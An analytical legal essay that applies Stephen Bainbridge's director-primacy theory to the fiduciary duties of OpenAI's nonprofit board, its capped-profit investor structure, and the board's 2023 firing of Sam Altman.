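# Stephen Bainbridge's theory of the board and the duties of nonprofit directors who control AI companies

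## Bainbridge's account of what a board is for

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is an artificial intelligence company controlled by a charity. In November 2023, the charity's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors had by then put billions of dollars into the business, including $13 billion from Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. Microsoft's chief executive learned of the firing a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI's charter, a published statement of its principles, contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, or for a stated purpose, rather than for oneself. The directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the corporation and its shareholders. It is harder to say whom a charity's directors serve when the charity controls a business with outside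 investors. Stephen Bainbridge's theory of the board helps here because it considers who should make a corporation's decisions separately from whose benefit they should serve.

Bainbridge is the William D. Warren Distinguished Professor of Law at the University of California, Los Angeles. He set out his theory of director primacy in the 2003 article *Director Primacy: The Means and Ends of Corporate Governance* and expanded it in the 2008 book *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice*. His later book *The Profit Motive* (2023) defends profit as the purpose of business corporations. General web searches found nothing by him on OpenAI, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, or the boards of charities, so applying his theory to OpenAI requires inference from his general work.

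### The duties of directors

American law places the same basic duties on the directors of businesses and charities. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation and not for a conflicting interest, so a director who owns land that the organisation wants to buy should disclose this and let others decide. Nonprofit directors also have a duty of obedience, which requires them to keep to the organisation's stated purpose. Some authorities treat this duty as part of loyalty.

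Courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. If a board builds a factory that fails, shareholders who sue must show that the directors failed to inform themselves, acted in bad faith or had a personal stake, not just that the factory was a bad idea. The duties also apply in some cases that the rule does not cover. *The Unnecessary Business Judgment Rule* (2013), a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, gives the example of faulty oversight, where the directors made no decision that the rule could protect.

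A nonprofit corporation has a charter and a board, as a business corporation does, but no shareholders. It may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Its charter also commits it to a purpose, whereas a modern business corporation's charter usually permits any lawful business. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit with federal tax exemption as a charity, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Its charter states that its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most human work, "benefits all of humanity", and rules out "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose the company's restructuring, quotes both phrases. Private investment came later, through a structure that the board designed to raise money while protecting the charitable purpose. *The Untold Nonprofit Story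 of OpenAI*, a legal commentary, points out that this protection depends on how the board members exercise their fiduciary duties.

### Who decides

Bainbridge starts from the premise that every organisation needs some way to turn the preferences of many people into a single decision. In *Micro-Symposium on Competing Theories of Corporate Governance*, a collection of short essays from a 2014 conference, he takes a spectrum from the economist Kenneth Arrow that runs from consensus to authority. Under consensus, everyone with a stake takes part in the decision, while under authority one central body decides without needing anyone else's approval. Authority works better where people have differing interests and unequal information.

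Nearly all shareholders in a large corporation want money, but they disagree about which decisions will bring it. They hold their shares for anywhere from days to decades, want different dividends depending on their tax brackets, and differ in whether they trust the managers to reinvest spare cash. They also know little about the firm. A company's disclosures take a long time to read, and a small holding almost never swings a vote, so a rational shareholder doesn't read them. Arrow argued that it is more efficient to send all the information once to a central place and make the decision there. Bainbridge infers that shareholders will prefer to hand the decisions irrevocably to a smaller group, the board.

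He therefore rejects the view that directors are the shareholders' agents, which scholars such as Lucian Bebchuk have used to argue for stronger shareholder powers. In director primacy the board's powers are "original and undelegated". This is somewhat at odds with an account in which shareholders delegate. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to say that a person who buys shares accepts an arrangement in which the board already holds the power, and gets no right to give the board orders.

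Yosifon (2025), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, summarises Bainbridge's reasons for giving this power to a board and not to the chief executive. Managers have their careers and much of their wealth in one firm, and may care more about building an empire than about returns to investors who hold many stocks. A board brings several perspectives, deliberation and some accountability. This part of the theory depends most on how boards behave in practice. Stewart (2009), in *Bainbridge's The New Corporate Governance (In Context)*, observed that if boards are still "rubber stamps" for managers, director primacy amounts to little more than managerialism, the rule of executives. OpenAI's directors did not act as a rubber stamp when they fired Altman, but he was back in his post within days.

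A body with the power of command can misuse it, but having someone review its decisions can create a second problem, which Bainbridge explains with another of Arrow's arguments. If B reviews every decision A makes, power has moved from A to B, and B now needs watching. Bainbridge holds that this is true even if B reviews only A's major decisions. He therefore treats authority and accountability as a trade-off, in which more of one means less of the other, and wants strong limits on shareholder control. His version goes further than Arrow's, who wrote of a reviewer that was "sufficiently strict and continuous". A judge can review whether a director took a bribe without taking over the decision to build the factory.

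The same reasoning shapes his view of the courts. In Bainbridge (2004), *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine*, he calls the rule corporate law's central doctrine and complains that there is little agreement on its justification. He describes two competing conceptions in the case law. One uses the rule to set how bad a decision must be before directors are liable for it, so judges have to assess the decision's quality, at least to a limited extent, by an objective measure. The other, which he favours, treats the rule as a doctrine of abstention, under which courts decline to review the decision at all. If judges review the merits, more claims survive summary judgment, the stage at which a court can end a case without a trial, and those claims settle for more.

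### For whose benefit

All of this concerns the means of running a corporation. As for the end, Bainbridge accepts shareholder wealth maximization, the norm that directors of a business corporation should aim at long-run gain for its shareholders. People often use "shareholder primacy" to mean both this norm and the idea that shareholders have ultimate control. Bainbridge (2020), in *Making Sense of the Business Roundtable's Reversal on Corporate Purpose*, distinguishes the two, accepting the norm and rejecting the idea of shareholder control. Yosifon infers that someone could reject profit as the goal and still want the board to have the dominant authority in pursuing a different one, and this is the implication that matters most for a charity.

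In *The Profit Motive*, Bainbridge holds that the purpose of the corporation is to maximise shareholder value sustainably and over the long term, and that the law does and should require this. Directors have wide discretion over how to do it. Much of what helps employees or customers also makes the firm more profitable, so the requirement determines a decision only when one group can gain solely at another's expense.

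Bainbridge's standard illustration is a board deciding whether to close an obsolete plant. Closing it would harm the plant's workers and their town, but benefit the shareholders, the creditors, the employees of a more modern plant that would take over the work, and the communities around that plant. Under shareholder wealth maximization, the board should clearly close the old plant. A board with a duty to everyone would have to weigh one town's interests against another's with no agreed way to compare them, and the directors could not know in advance whether their choice was lawful.

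That argument is his main reply to stakeholder theory, the view that directors should serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Many people consider the theory compatible with a model developed by the legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, in which the board mediates among all the groups with something at risk in the firm. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, issued a statement committing its members to all their stakeholders. Lipton (2024) notes in *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*, her review of Bainbridge's book, that the statement listed shareholders last. *The Profit Motive* argues that executives who really tried to run companies that way would find it impossible, because nobody can construct the necessary metrics and no manager could balance so many interests even with them.

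Stakeholder advocates have a serious objection, which is that shareholders can profit from risks that others bear, and Bainbridge himself explains how this happens. Suppose a corporation borrows $2,000 from a bank and can put the money into one of two ventures. The cautious one returns $3,000 with a probability of 10%, $2,000 with 80% and $1,000 with 10%, for an expected return of $2,000. The risky one returns $5,000 with a probability of 20%, $2,000 with 60% and nothing with 20%, for an expected return of $2,200. The bank is repaid first but, leaving interest aside, never gets back more than it lent. On average it recovers $1,900 from the cautious venture and $1,600 from the risky one, which leaves the shareholders an average of $100 and $600 respectively. Limited liability protects the shareholders' personal assets, so they prefer the risky venture, and the bank bears the extra risk. Pollution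 can arise in the same way, when a paper mill's shareholders profit from a risk borne by the people who live downstream.

Bainbridge grants that corporations push costs onto others in this way, and asks whether an instruction to maximise profit encourages it. Defenders of profit maximisation usually answer that regulation should limit the harm. Yosifon reports the critics' reply that profit-seeking firms will try to influence legislators as hard as they try to influence customers. If the critics are right, that is a reason to build the restraint into the company itself, and control by a charity is one way to do so.

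Two cases dominate the separate dispute over whether American law imposes the norm. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), minority shareholders complained that Henry Ford was withholding dividends while he expanded production and cut car prices. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend but did not stop the expansion. It distinguished incidental spending on employees, such as a hospital for their use, from "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a defensive share plan that the two men who controlled craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted to limit eBay's position as a minority shareholder. The court accepted that the two men did not believe craigslist should be about shareholder wealth, but held that directors could not use such a plan to defend a strategy that did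 not aim at shareholder wealth.

Jeffrey Lipshaw, the law professor whom Bainbridge was answering in 2020, considers the famous passages in these cases dicta, or remarks not necessary to the result. He finds such passages in only two unusual situations. One is the "confession" case, in which the person in control openly admits to putting other interests first. The other is the sale of a whole company, as in *Revlon* (1986), where directors must get the best deal for the shareholders.

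Bainbridge answers that the defendants in the confession cases lost because they confessed, which makes the norm the rule of decision. To explain *Revlon*, he compares selling one division with selling the whole company. Suppose a company has two bids for a division, one with more cash and one with better protection for creditors. It may take the lower bid, because a good reputation with lenders will make future borrowing cheaper, which benefits the shareholders. When the whole company is for sale, the shareholders are about to take their cash and leave, so they cannot benefit later. The rule that directors' actions must be rationally related to shareholders' interests therefore gives opposite results in the two sales. He also cites the writings of Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, and argues by analogy with international law that the views of such an eminent jurist are evidence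 of what the law is.

The *Revlon* argument is the best of these. Bainbridge concedes that other scholars also read the *eBay* passage as dicta, one of them because the court had two other grounds for striking down the plan. He cites a study by David Klein and Neal Devins, who found that the distinction between holding and dictum played an important role in fewer than 1 in 2,000 federal trial court cases. That suggests judges seldom refuse to follow a remark from a higher court, but it doesn't show that this particular remark is law. Strine's essays may be authoritative, but they are not judgments. Because courts nearly always invoke the business judgment rule and dismiss such claims, as the two professors agree, the norm has legal force mainly against directors who announce that they are ignoring it.

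### What carries over to a charity

Bainbridge's case for board authority also applies to a charity, and in one respect it is stronger there. OpenAI's charity exists to benefit humanity, which is even less able than scattered shareholders to run a company by consensus. Its beneficiaries have far more varied interests than any body of shareholders, know less about the company, and have no meeting at which to vote, so somebody has to decide for them. Bainbridge also notes that versions of the business judgment rule have spread well beyond the corporation, to general partnerships and even to reciprocal insurance exchanges, in which policyholders insure one another. But the members of those organisations have their own money at stake, unlike the charity's beneficiaries, and that difference affects accountability, the other half of his trade-off.

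Shareholders have some protection when courts abstain from reviewing a board's decisions. They can vote, sell or sue, all in limited doses, as George Georgiev puts it in the same *Micro-Symposium*. A charity's beneficiaries cannot vote its directors out or sell their interest in it. Deference to the board therefore leaves them less protected than shareholders, and a reader could accept everything Bainbridge says about business corporations and still want closer review of charities. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies in general, a "social business judgment standard" under which courts would examine whether a board took its job seriously when making major decisions about the technology. Bainbridge would presumably raise Arrow's objection that part of the decision then passes to the judge. That objection is much stronger against a court that weighs the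 merits of the decision than against one that asks only whether the directors considered the charity's purpose at all.

The profit norm does not carry over to charities, because it depends on shareholders, who receive whatever remains after everyone else has been paid, and a charity has nobody in that position. Henry Ford's offence in *Dodge* was a general plan to benefit mankind, which is very nearly the purpose for which OpenAI's charity exists. A director of that charity would instead do damage by admitting that the board was running the organisation for private gain.

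Bainbridge's history of corporate purpose offers a closer parallel. Early American corporations had to state specific purposes in their charters, and a transaction outside those purposes was *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's powers) and void. In 1892, an Illinois court applied the doctrine to a bank's gift to a local manufacturer. In 1896, a New York court allowed the piano maker Steinway to spend moderately on a church, a school, a library and baths for its workers, because the company benefited too. Bainbridge describes the doctrine as having almost no force today for business corporations, where disputes about purpose have become disputes about fiduciary duty. For charities, the doctrine's central idea still has force through the duty of obedience. Like the directors in Bainbridge's theory, charity directors have broad authority over how to pursue the organization's purpose, but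 the charter determines what that purpose is.

How much a charity's purpose settles depends on its wording. A charity that runs a hospital in one town has a purpose nearly as definite as profit. OpenAI's phrase "benefits all of humanity" is much less definite, so Bainbridge's complaint about stakeholder governance applies fully to OpenAI. Suppose the board must choose between releasing a powerful model now and holding it back for a year. Early release might speed up medical research and also help someone build a weapon. Patients and potential victims are equally part of humanity, and the phrase gives the directors no way to weigh their interests against each other. It excludes some choices, above all those that serve only private gain, and leaves the rest to the board's judgment.

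Yosifon applies the theory to the public benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. He concludes that these directors have more freedom than ordinary ones because they choose among ends as well as means, and he warns against expecting them to be gentler. His example is an AI company formed partly to protect the environment. Its board might decide that the eventual environmental gains from faster AI justify calamitous local damage from the energy needed to train it. His prediction should hold at least as well for a charity with a purpose as broad as OpenAI's, whose directors answer to no shareholders. OpenAI's board acted boldly when it fired the chief executive after giving a $13 billion investor a minute's notice.

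## Whom the directors served in OpenAI's capped-profit structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, so its directors had one organisation to serve. The nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui told Rob Wiblin in an interview that by 2019 OpenAI had raised about $130 million of the $1 billion it had hoped for, and that the board had concluded donations would never pay for the research. The board created a for-profit partnership beneath the charity, let employees and outsiders invest in it, and capped what each investor could earn. From then until October 2025, one board controlled both the charity and a group of companies that held investors' money.

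| Entity | Who held a stake | Who made the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit parent | Nobody | Its board of directors |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit parent, which owned all of it | The nonprofit parent |
| OpenAI LP, formed in 2019 | The nonprofit parent, employees and early investors | OpenAI GP LLC, as general partner |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, formed later | OpenAI LP and Microsoft | OpenAI GP LLC, as manager |

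OpenAI GP LLC existed only so that the nonprofit could control the companies that had investors. Microsoft invested in OpenAI Global, the limited liability company at the bottom of the structure. OpenAI called Microsoft a "minority owner" on its website until December 2023, when it changed the description to a right to share in profits. Chan Loui suspects that questions from antitrust authorities prompted the change. Employees and some newer investors held their stakes through other companies, about which little is public.

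### The charity at the top

The directors of a charity find its purpose in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that it files with the state. OpenAI's original certificate committed it to researching, developing and distributing AI technology that would benefit the public, and to making that technology open source "when applicable". *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Chan Loui et al.) treats this as the legal purpose. But Not For Private Gain's letter of April 2025 cites an amendment filed in April 2020, with the now familiar wording about benefiting all of humanity. An amendment replaces what it amends, so the newer wording should have bound the board from 2020 onwards.

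The difference matters when research and safety conflict. Chan Loui thought that taking private money in 2019 was consistent with the original purpose, because the charity existed to support research and research had become so expensive. Under the 2020 wording, research is only a means, so a board that came to think a particular system was harmful would have good reason, and perhaps an obligation, to stop work on it.

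The leading Delaware authority on such duties is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which concerned a family foundation. For eleven years Fred Kirby was the foundation's only member, which gave him the power to elect its directors. He secretly made his wife and four children members, and together they later removed his three siblings from the board. The foundation had also swapped about 1.1 million shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for about 2.1 million shares in American Express that Alleghany owned. It faced a deadline to sell because of a federal tax on private foundations with large business holdings. (OpenAI's nonprofit, a public charity, did not face that tax.) The siblings sued over control of the board, and Delaware's Attorney General joined them and also challenged the swap.

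The court in *Oberly* held that the people who control a charity have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets, because a charity has a limited purpose rather than a general business one. Any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers. Fred still won, because the swap had taken place at market prices and the court found it fair. He had treated his siblings badly, but he owed his duties to the foundation, not to them. The court also refused to second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions any more than it would those of a business. *Oberly* therefore holds charity directors to a stricter duty than business directors, while leaving them nearly as much room for judgment. Under the case, OpenAI's board could hold back a dangerous model with little legal risk. Giving away the charity's stake in the business would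 be riskier, because the stake was an asset that the special duty required the board to protect.

The Charter is separate from the certificate, and its sentence about a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity is less likely to be legally binding. In *Oberly*, a close parallel, Fred's siblings relied on a 1966 letter in which their father hoped that later generations of the family would take an interest in managing the foundation. The court gave the letter no legal weight because the father could have amended the foundation's documents if he had wanted to bind anyone, but it accepted that such a letter might help to interpret an ambiguous certificate. A court would probably treat the Charter the same way, so it might use the Charter to interpret "benefits all of humanity" but would not find a freestanding duty in it. The same applies to the goal of research "unconstrained by a need to generate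 financial return", which OpenAI (2017) gave when registering in California. Chan Loui considers that wording more aspirational than the certificate's.

Sam Altman described the duty more accurately to the United States Senate in May 2023. He testified, in a passage quoted in Not For Private Gain's letter, that each director must further the nonprofit's mission and that its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". On this account, the directors serve the corporation, and humanity benefits through the corporation's purpose. A duty owed directly to humanity would be unworkable because people's interests conflict. OpenAI has also resisted the idea that trust law adds anything. In a letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) denied having breached a "purported charitable trust", and the word "purported" casts doubt on whether the trust exists.

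### The companies below it

OpenAI GP LLC is the simplest case. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, members manage an LLC unless their agreement provides otherwise, and the nonprofit was this LLC's only member. Its managers' loyalties follow from *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988). Panhandle, a pipeline company, was about to distribute the shares of its gas-producing subsidiary, Anadarko, to its own shareholders. The day before the distribution, Anadarko's board voted 3–2 for contracts that favoured Panhandle. Investors had already bought about three million Anadarko shares in advance trading, and Anadarko later argued that its directors had owed those future shareholders a duty.

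The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because Panhandle owned all of Anadarko until the distribution, and the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the interests of the parent and its shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so if the same rule applies to a limited liability company, whoever managed OpenAI GP LLC had to serve the charity and its purpose.

That rule does not apply to OpenAI LP or OpenAI Global, because both had outside investors. In a limited partnership, the general partner manages the business and owes fiduciary duties to the limited partners, who supply money and have little say. If the general partner is a company, the people who run that company make the decisions. The Delaware Court of Chancery (1991) considered whether those people owed the investors any duties in
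*In re USACafes*, three days after *Oberly*. The partnership had sold substantially all its assets for $72.6 million, or $10.25 a unit, and unitholders sued the general partner's directors, among others.

The court held that the directors of a corporate general partner owe duties to the partnership and its investors. Delaware Litigation's *Court Rejects Fiduciary Duty Claims Based on Limitations in Agreement* (2011) reports that the decision rested on the general principle that people who control someone else's property may not deliberately use it to benefit themselves at the owner's expense "without implied or express agreement". Business Law Today quotes the judge's example of directors of the general partner who set up a new company and sell it the partnership's assets for too little. He thought it unimaginable that such directors had breached no duty.

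Later judges have kept the duty narrow. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Rules on a Controller's Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* (2020) describes *77 Charters*, in which the court called the scope of this liability limited but held that the duty "surely" forbids a controller to use its power to benefit itself at the entity's expense. Marks (2015), in *Piercing the Fiduciary Veil*, found that several decisions depended on whether the individual actually exercised control. Delaware judges have applied the same reasoning to a general partner's parent companies. Critics of the doctrine include the blog Kentucky Business Entity Law (2020), which calls *USACafes* "highly questionable".

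OpenAI advertised the nonprofit's control of the for-profit. *Our structure* says that the nonprofit has "always" governed and controlled the for-profit, and an investor relying on *USACafes* would need to prove that control. Under the default rules, the directors therefore had a full duty to the charity and a limited one to the investors, and these duties could conflict when a decision was good for the mission but bad for profits.

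### What the investors signed

Delaware lets the parties settle such a conflict in advance. Its partnership and limited liability company statutes both aim to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. The company statute, as published by FindLaw, allows an agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate duties, including fiduciary duties, and the partnership statute has a matching provision. According to *Did You Know*, by the law firm Akin Gump, the traditional duties of loyalty and care apply if the agreement has no such terms.

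No agreement can remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. This unwritten term in every contract bars one party from using its discretion arbitrarily or in bad faith to deprive the other of what they bargained for. Courts use it to fill gaps in a contract, not to override its written terms.

Judges also read waivers strictly. Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties* reports a 2021 case in which the court required a "plain and unambiguous" intention to eliminate fiduciary duties. In *Miller v. American Real Estate Partners* (2001), Leo Strine, a judge whose later essays Bainbridge cites, allowed a claim against a general partner owned by the investor Carl Icahn because the drafters had not clearly waived fiduciary duties.

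OpenAI gave its investors unusually blunt terms. According to OpenAI (2019), they all agreed that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the later company's operating agreement, which provides that the company's duties to the nonprofit's mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The agreement also warns investors that the company may never make a profit and advises them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Because investors accepted the Charter as a term of their contract, it had firmer legal force in the business than in the nonprofit that wrote it.

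A warning alone might not have been enough. Panhandle had told the market that Anadarko's contracts would get worse, and the court took this into account. But when Anadarko asked for a rehearing, the judges said that disclosure cannot substitute for loyalty. OpenAI's terms were stronger than a disclosure because they were part of an agreement that the statutes give effect to.

Not For Private Gain reads the agreement as changing the company's fiduciary duties to match the nonprofit's. The published wording supports a slightly narrower reading. An obligation to make money still exists when another duty takes precedence over it, and the quoted words don't permit directors to enrich themselves. The full agreement is not public and may contain a broader waiver. Under the published terms alone, investors would still have a strong claim against a director who sold OpenAI's technology cheaply to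 his own company.

To guard against conflicts of interest, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might diverge. In March 2019 three of the eight directors were employees: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The charitable foundation of a fourth director, Reid Hoffman, was among the investors. Chan Loui points out that OpenAI counted a director as independent if he held no equity, so Altman could qualify as independent while running the company.

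The board also decided when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, and from that point Microsoft and the other investors had no right to the technology or to profits from it. The nonprofit's directors could therefore cut the investors off from what might be the company's most valuable product with a single decision.

### A profitable model that the board withholds

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put $10 million into the partnership in that round could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. Chan Loui, who believes that Microsoft had the same multiple, calculated that a $10 billion investment would entitle Microsoft to as much as $1 trillion. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds.

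The company now finishes a model that would sell well, but the board refuses to release it because it fears the model would help people build biological weapons. If the investor would have received $300 million with the release and will receive $50 million without it, the decision costs the investor $250 million. The nonprofit shares the loss if the release would have taken the investor's stake past the $1 billion cap. For example, if the stake would have earned $1.5 billion with the release and $800 million without it, the investor loses $200 million and the nonprofit loses $500 million.

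Under the default rules, the investor could sue the general partner and, relying on *USACafes*, the nonprofit and its directors. The investor would claim that they had used the partnership's property to pursue the charity's goals at the partnership's expense. The board's safest answer would be that a model that helped someone carry out an attack could hurt the business through lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The business judgment rule would protect that forecast if it was informed. The directors could add that they had gained nothing personally.

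That defence would be much weaker if the minutes recorded that the directors expected a large profit even after all those costs but withheld the model for humanity's sake. Such minutes would be an admission like Henry Ford's. It is uncertain whether success in a charitable mission counts as an "advantage" to the controller, since the judge's illustration in *USACafes* involved directors who paid themselves. The investor's claim would be arguable but not strong.

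Under OpenAI's contract, those minutes would instead be the board's best evidence, because they show the directors putting the mission ahead of profit, as every investor had agreed they should. The implied covenant would not help the investor either, because the parties had expressly addressed the point. The investor would need to show that safety was a pretext. If the directors had withheld the model from the public while licensing it to a start-up that one of them owned, or had delayed it to frighten investors into selling their stakes at a low price, both the implied covenant and what remained of the duty of loyalty would support a claim.

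Employees with stakes were in a weaker position. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed one of the related companies and contained the same notice about mission and profit. Under the agreement, a departing member had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, or the company would cancel all of that member's units. An engineer who resigned over the withheld model, believing the board had acted in bad faith, would have had to give up either the legal claim or the stake.

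### The investors and Bainbridge's profit norm

The board of an ordinary business corporation would violate Bainbridge's norm of shareholder wealth maximization if it withheld a profitable model and admitted that it was sacrificing the shareholders' interests. OpenAI's directors may have owed investors profit but had an excuse for not pursuing it, or the norm may not have applied to those investors at all.

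One argument that OpenAI's directors served the nonprofit rather than the investors depends on who received the surplus, but the high cap on investors' returns weakens it. At least on paper, the nonprofit stood where shareholders stand in an ordinary company, because it received what was left after the investors reached their cap. The investors looked a little like lenders, since the most they could receive was fixed. A board that worked for the holder of the surplus would therefore have been working for the nonprofit. But an investor who could make up to 100 times his money cares about profit in almost the same way as a shareholder, and the nonprofit's surplus began only after returns that few companies have ever produced.

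The better argument is that OpenAI's investors consented. They presumably wanted to make money, as Bainbridge's shareholders do, but they accepted written terms that ranked profit second. The statute governing that type of company gives effect to such terms. The terms also influenced who invested. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, reads the design as an attempt to attract people who shared the long-term vision, and OpenAI described its first backers as "mission-aligned". By the time of Altman's firing, investors valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion, so many of them plainly expected a profit, though their contract gave them no right to insist on one.

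In *eBay v. Newmark*, by contrast, craigslist was an ordinary corporation and eBay held its shares on ordinary terms. If eBay had instead bought into a limited liability company on OpenAI's terms, craigslist's controllers could have answered its complaint about profit by pointing to the agreement. The norm of shareholder wealth maximization therefore did not cover OpenAI's investors. Bainbridge's theory does not oblige a board to pursue a goal that its investors have agreed to put second, and his argument for leaving decisions to the board would apply to a decision to withhold a model as much as to one about an obsolete plant.

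## Whether the board could lawfully fire Sam Altman, and who could challenge it

OpenAI's directors had to defend firing the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board voted to dismiss him and to remove both him and the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

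More than 90% of employees then signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Foley & Lardner recounted in LegalTech News. Sutskever signed too. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board and the other three directors left. Bret Taylor, a former head of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, joined.

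The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust in Altman rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Former directors and executives gave further evidence in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. Sutskever confirmed that he had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner cited Altman's lack of candour, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints from two of his senior managers, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

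### The power to remove a chief executive

In Bainbridge's sense, a board holds ultimate authority only if it can dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's board plainly could. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but this has little legal importance because a board with the power to fire someone doesn't have to show that it had no choice.

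The best objection is that the four directors left Brockman, the board's chair, out of their deliberations. Bylaws often require that every director get notice of special meetings, and if the four broke such a rule, a court might have set the vote aside. But they were a majority, so they could have called a proper meeting and voted the same way. Having to vote again would have given Altman some time to win a director over, which may be what the four wanted to prevent.

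### Conflicts of interest

The three independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Sutskever did, and the firing put his stake at risk by derailing a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Foley & Lardner saw no director who stood to gain at the organisation's expense, unless some had acted mainly to keep their seats.

Sutskever's pre-trial testimony, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, lends that exception some support. He remembered an article Toner published in October 2023 as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for its rival Anthropic. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever favoured it. Toner may therefore have had a personal reason to want Altman gone. But even if she had abstained, and Altman had too because his own job was at stake, the other three directors would have outvoted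 Brockman.

Over the weekend after the firing, the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he had opposed it and recalled that his colleagues were more supportive. He did not know which side had made the first approach, and the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A director with a financial interest in Anthropic would have had a serious conflict, but nothing in Sutskever's testimony shows that any director had such an interest.

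### What the directors knew

Delaware courts treat a decision as uninformed only if the directors were grossly negligent, which is hard to prove. The independent directors had discussed Altman's conduct with Sutskever and asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors also had their own experience to draw on. Toner testified that she first heard of ChatGPT's release after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. In recorded testimony at the trial, Murati supported the memo's substance, saying that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

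The directors checked very little of this. In one part of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the safety review for a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon and could not say whether the model had gone through the review. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other employees, but he did not know whether anyone had. When asked why he had not approached those employees himself, he said it "didn't occur" to him. The board's announcement had described a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer.

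The directors did not warn Altman because Sutskever believed that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them, but they could have interviewed two or three trusted employees in confidence. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He also told the court that his colleagues had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Although critical, this testimony helps the directors because it shows that they consulted lawyers, and Delaware judges look favourably on directors who consult advisers. The experts interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) blamed poor governance more than the lawyers.

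This is the weakest part of the board's defence, though it would probably have held. The directors asked for evidence, received 52 pages of it and recognised the behaviour from their own meetings, so they were careless at worst. Failing to foresee the staff revolt was a much bigger mistake, but mostly one of judgment. They appointed two interim chief executives in four days. The second, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

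### The charity's purpose and the threat of collapse

WilmerHale's finding contradicts the common assumption that the board fired Altman to stop him from releasing something dangerous. The directors can still claim to have acted for the mission. They cannot steer a company towards a charitable purpose if its chief executive keeps them uninformed, so a loss of trust was a sufficient reason to fire him. According to the Daily Journal, Taylor told reporters that the review also concluded that the old board "acted in good faith". His account carries some weight because he joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back and had no obvious reason to flatter his predecessors.

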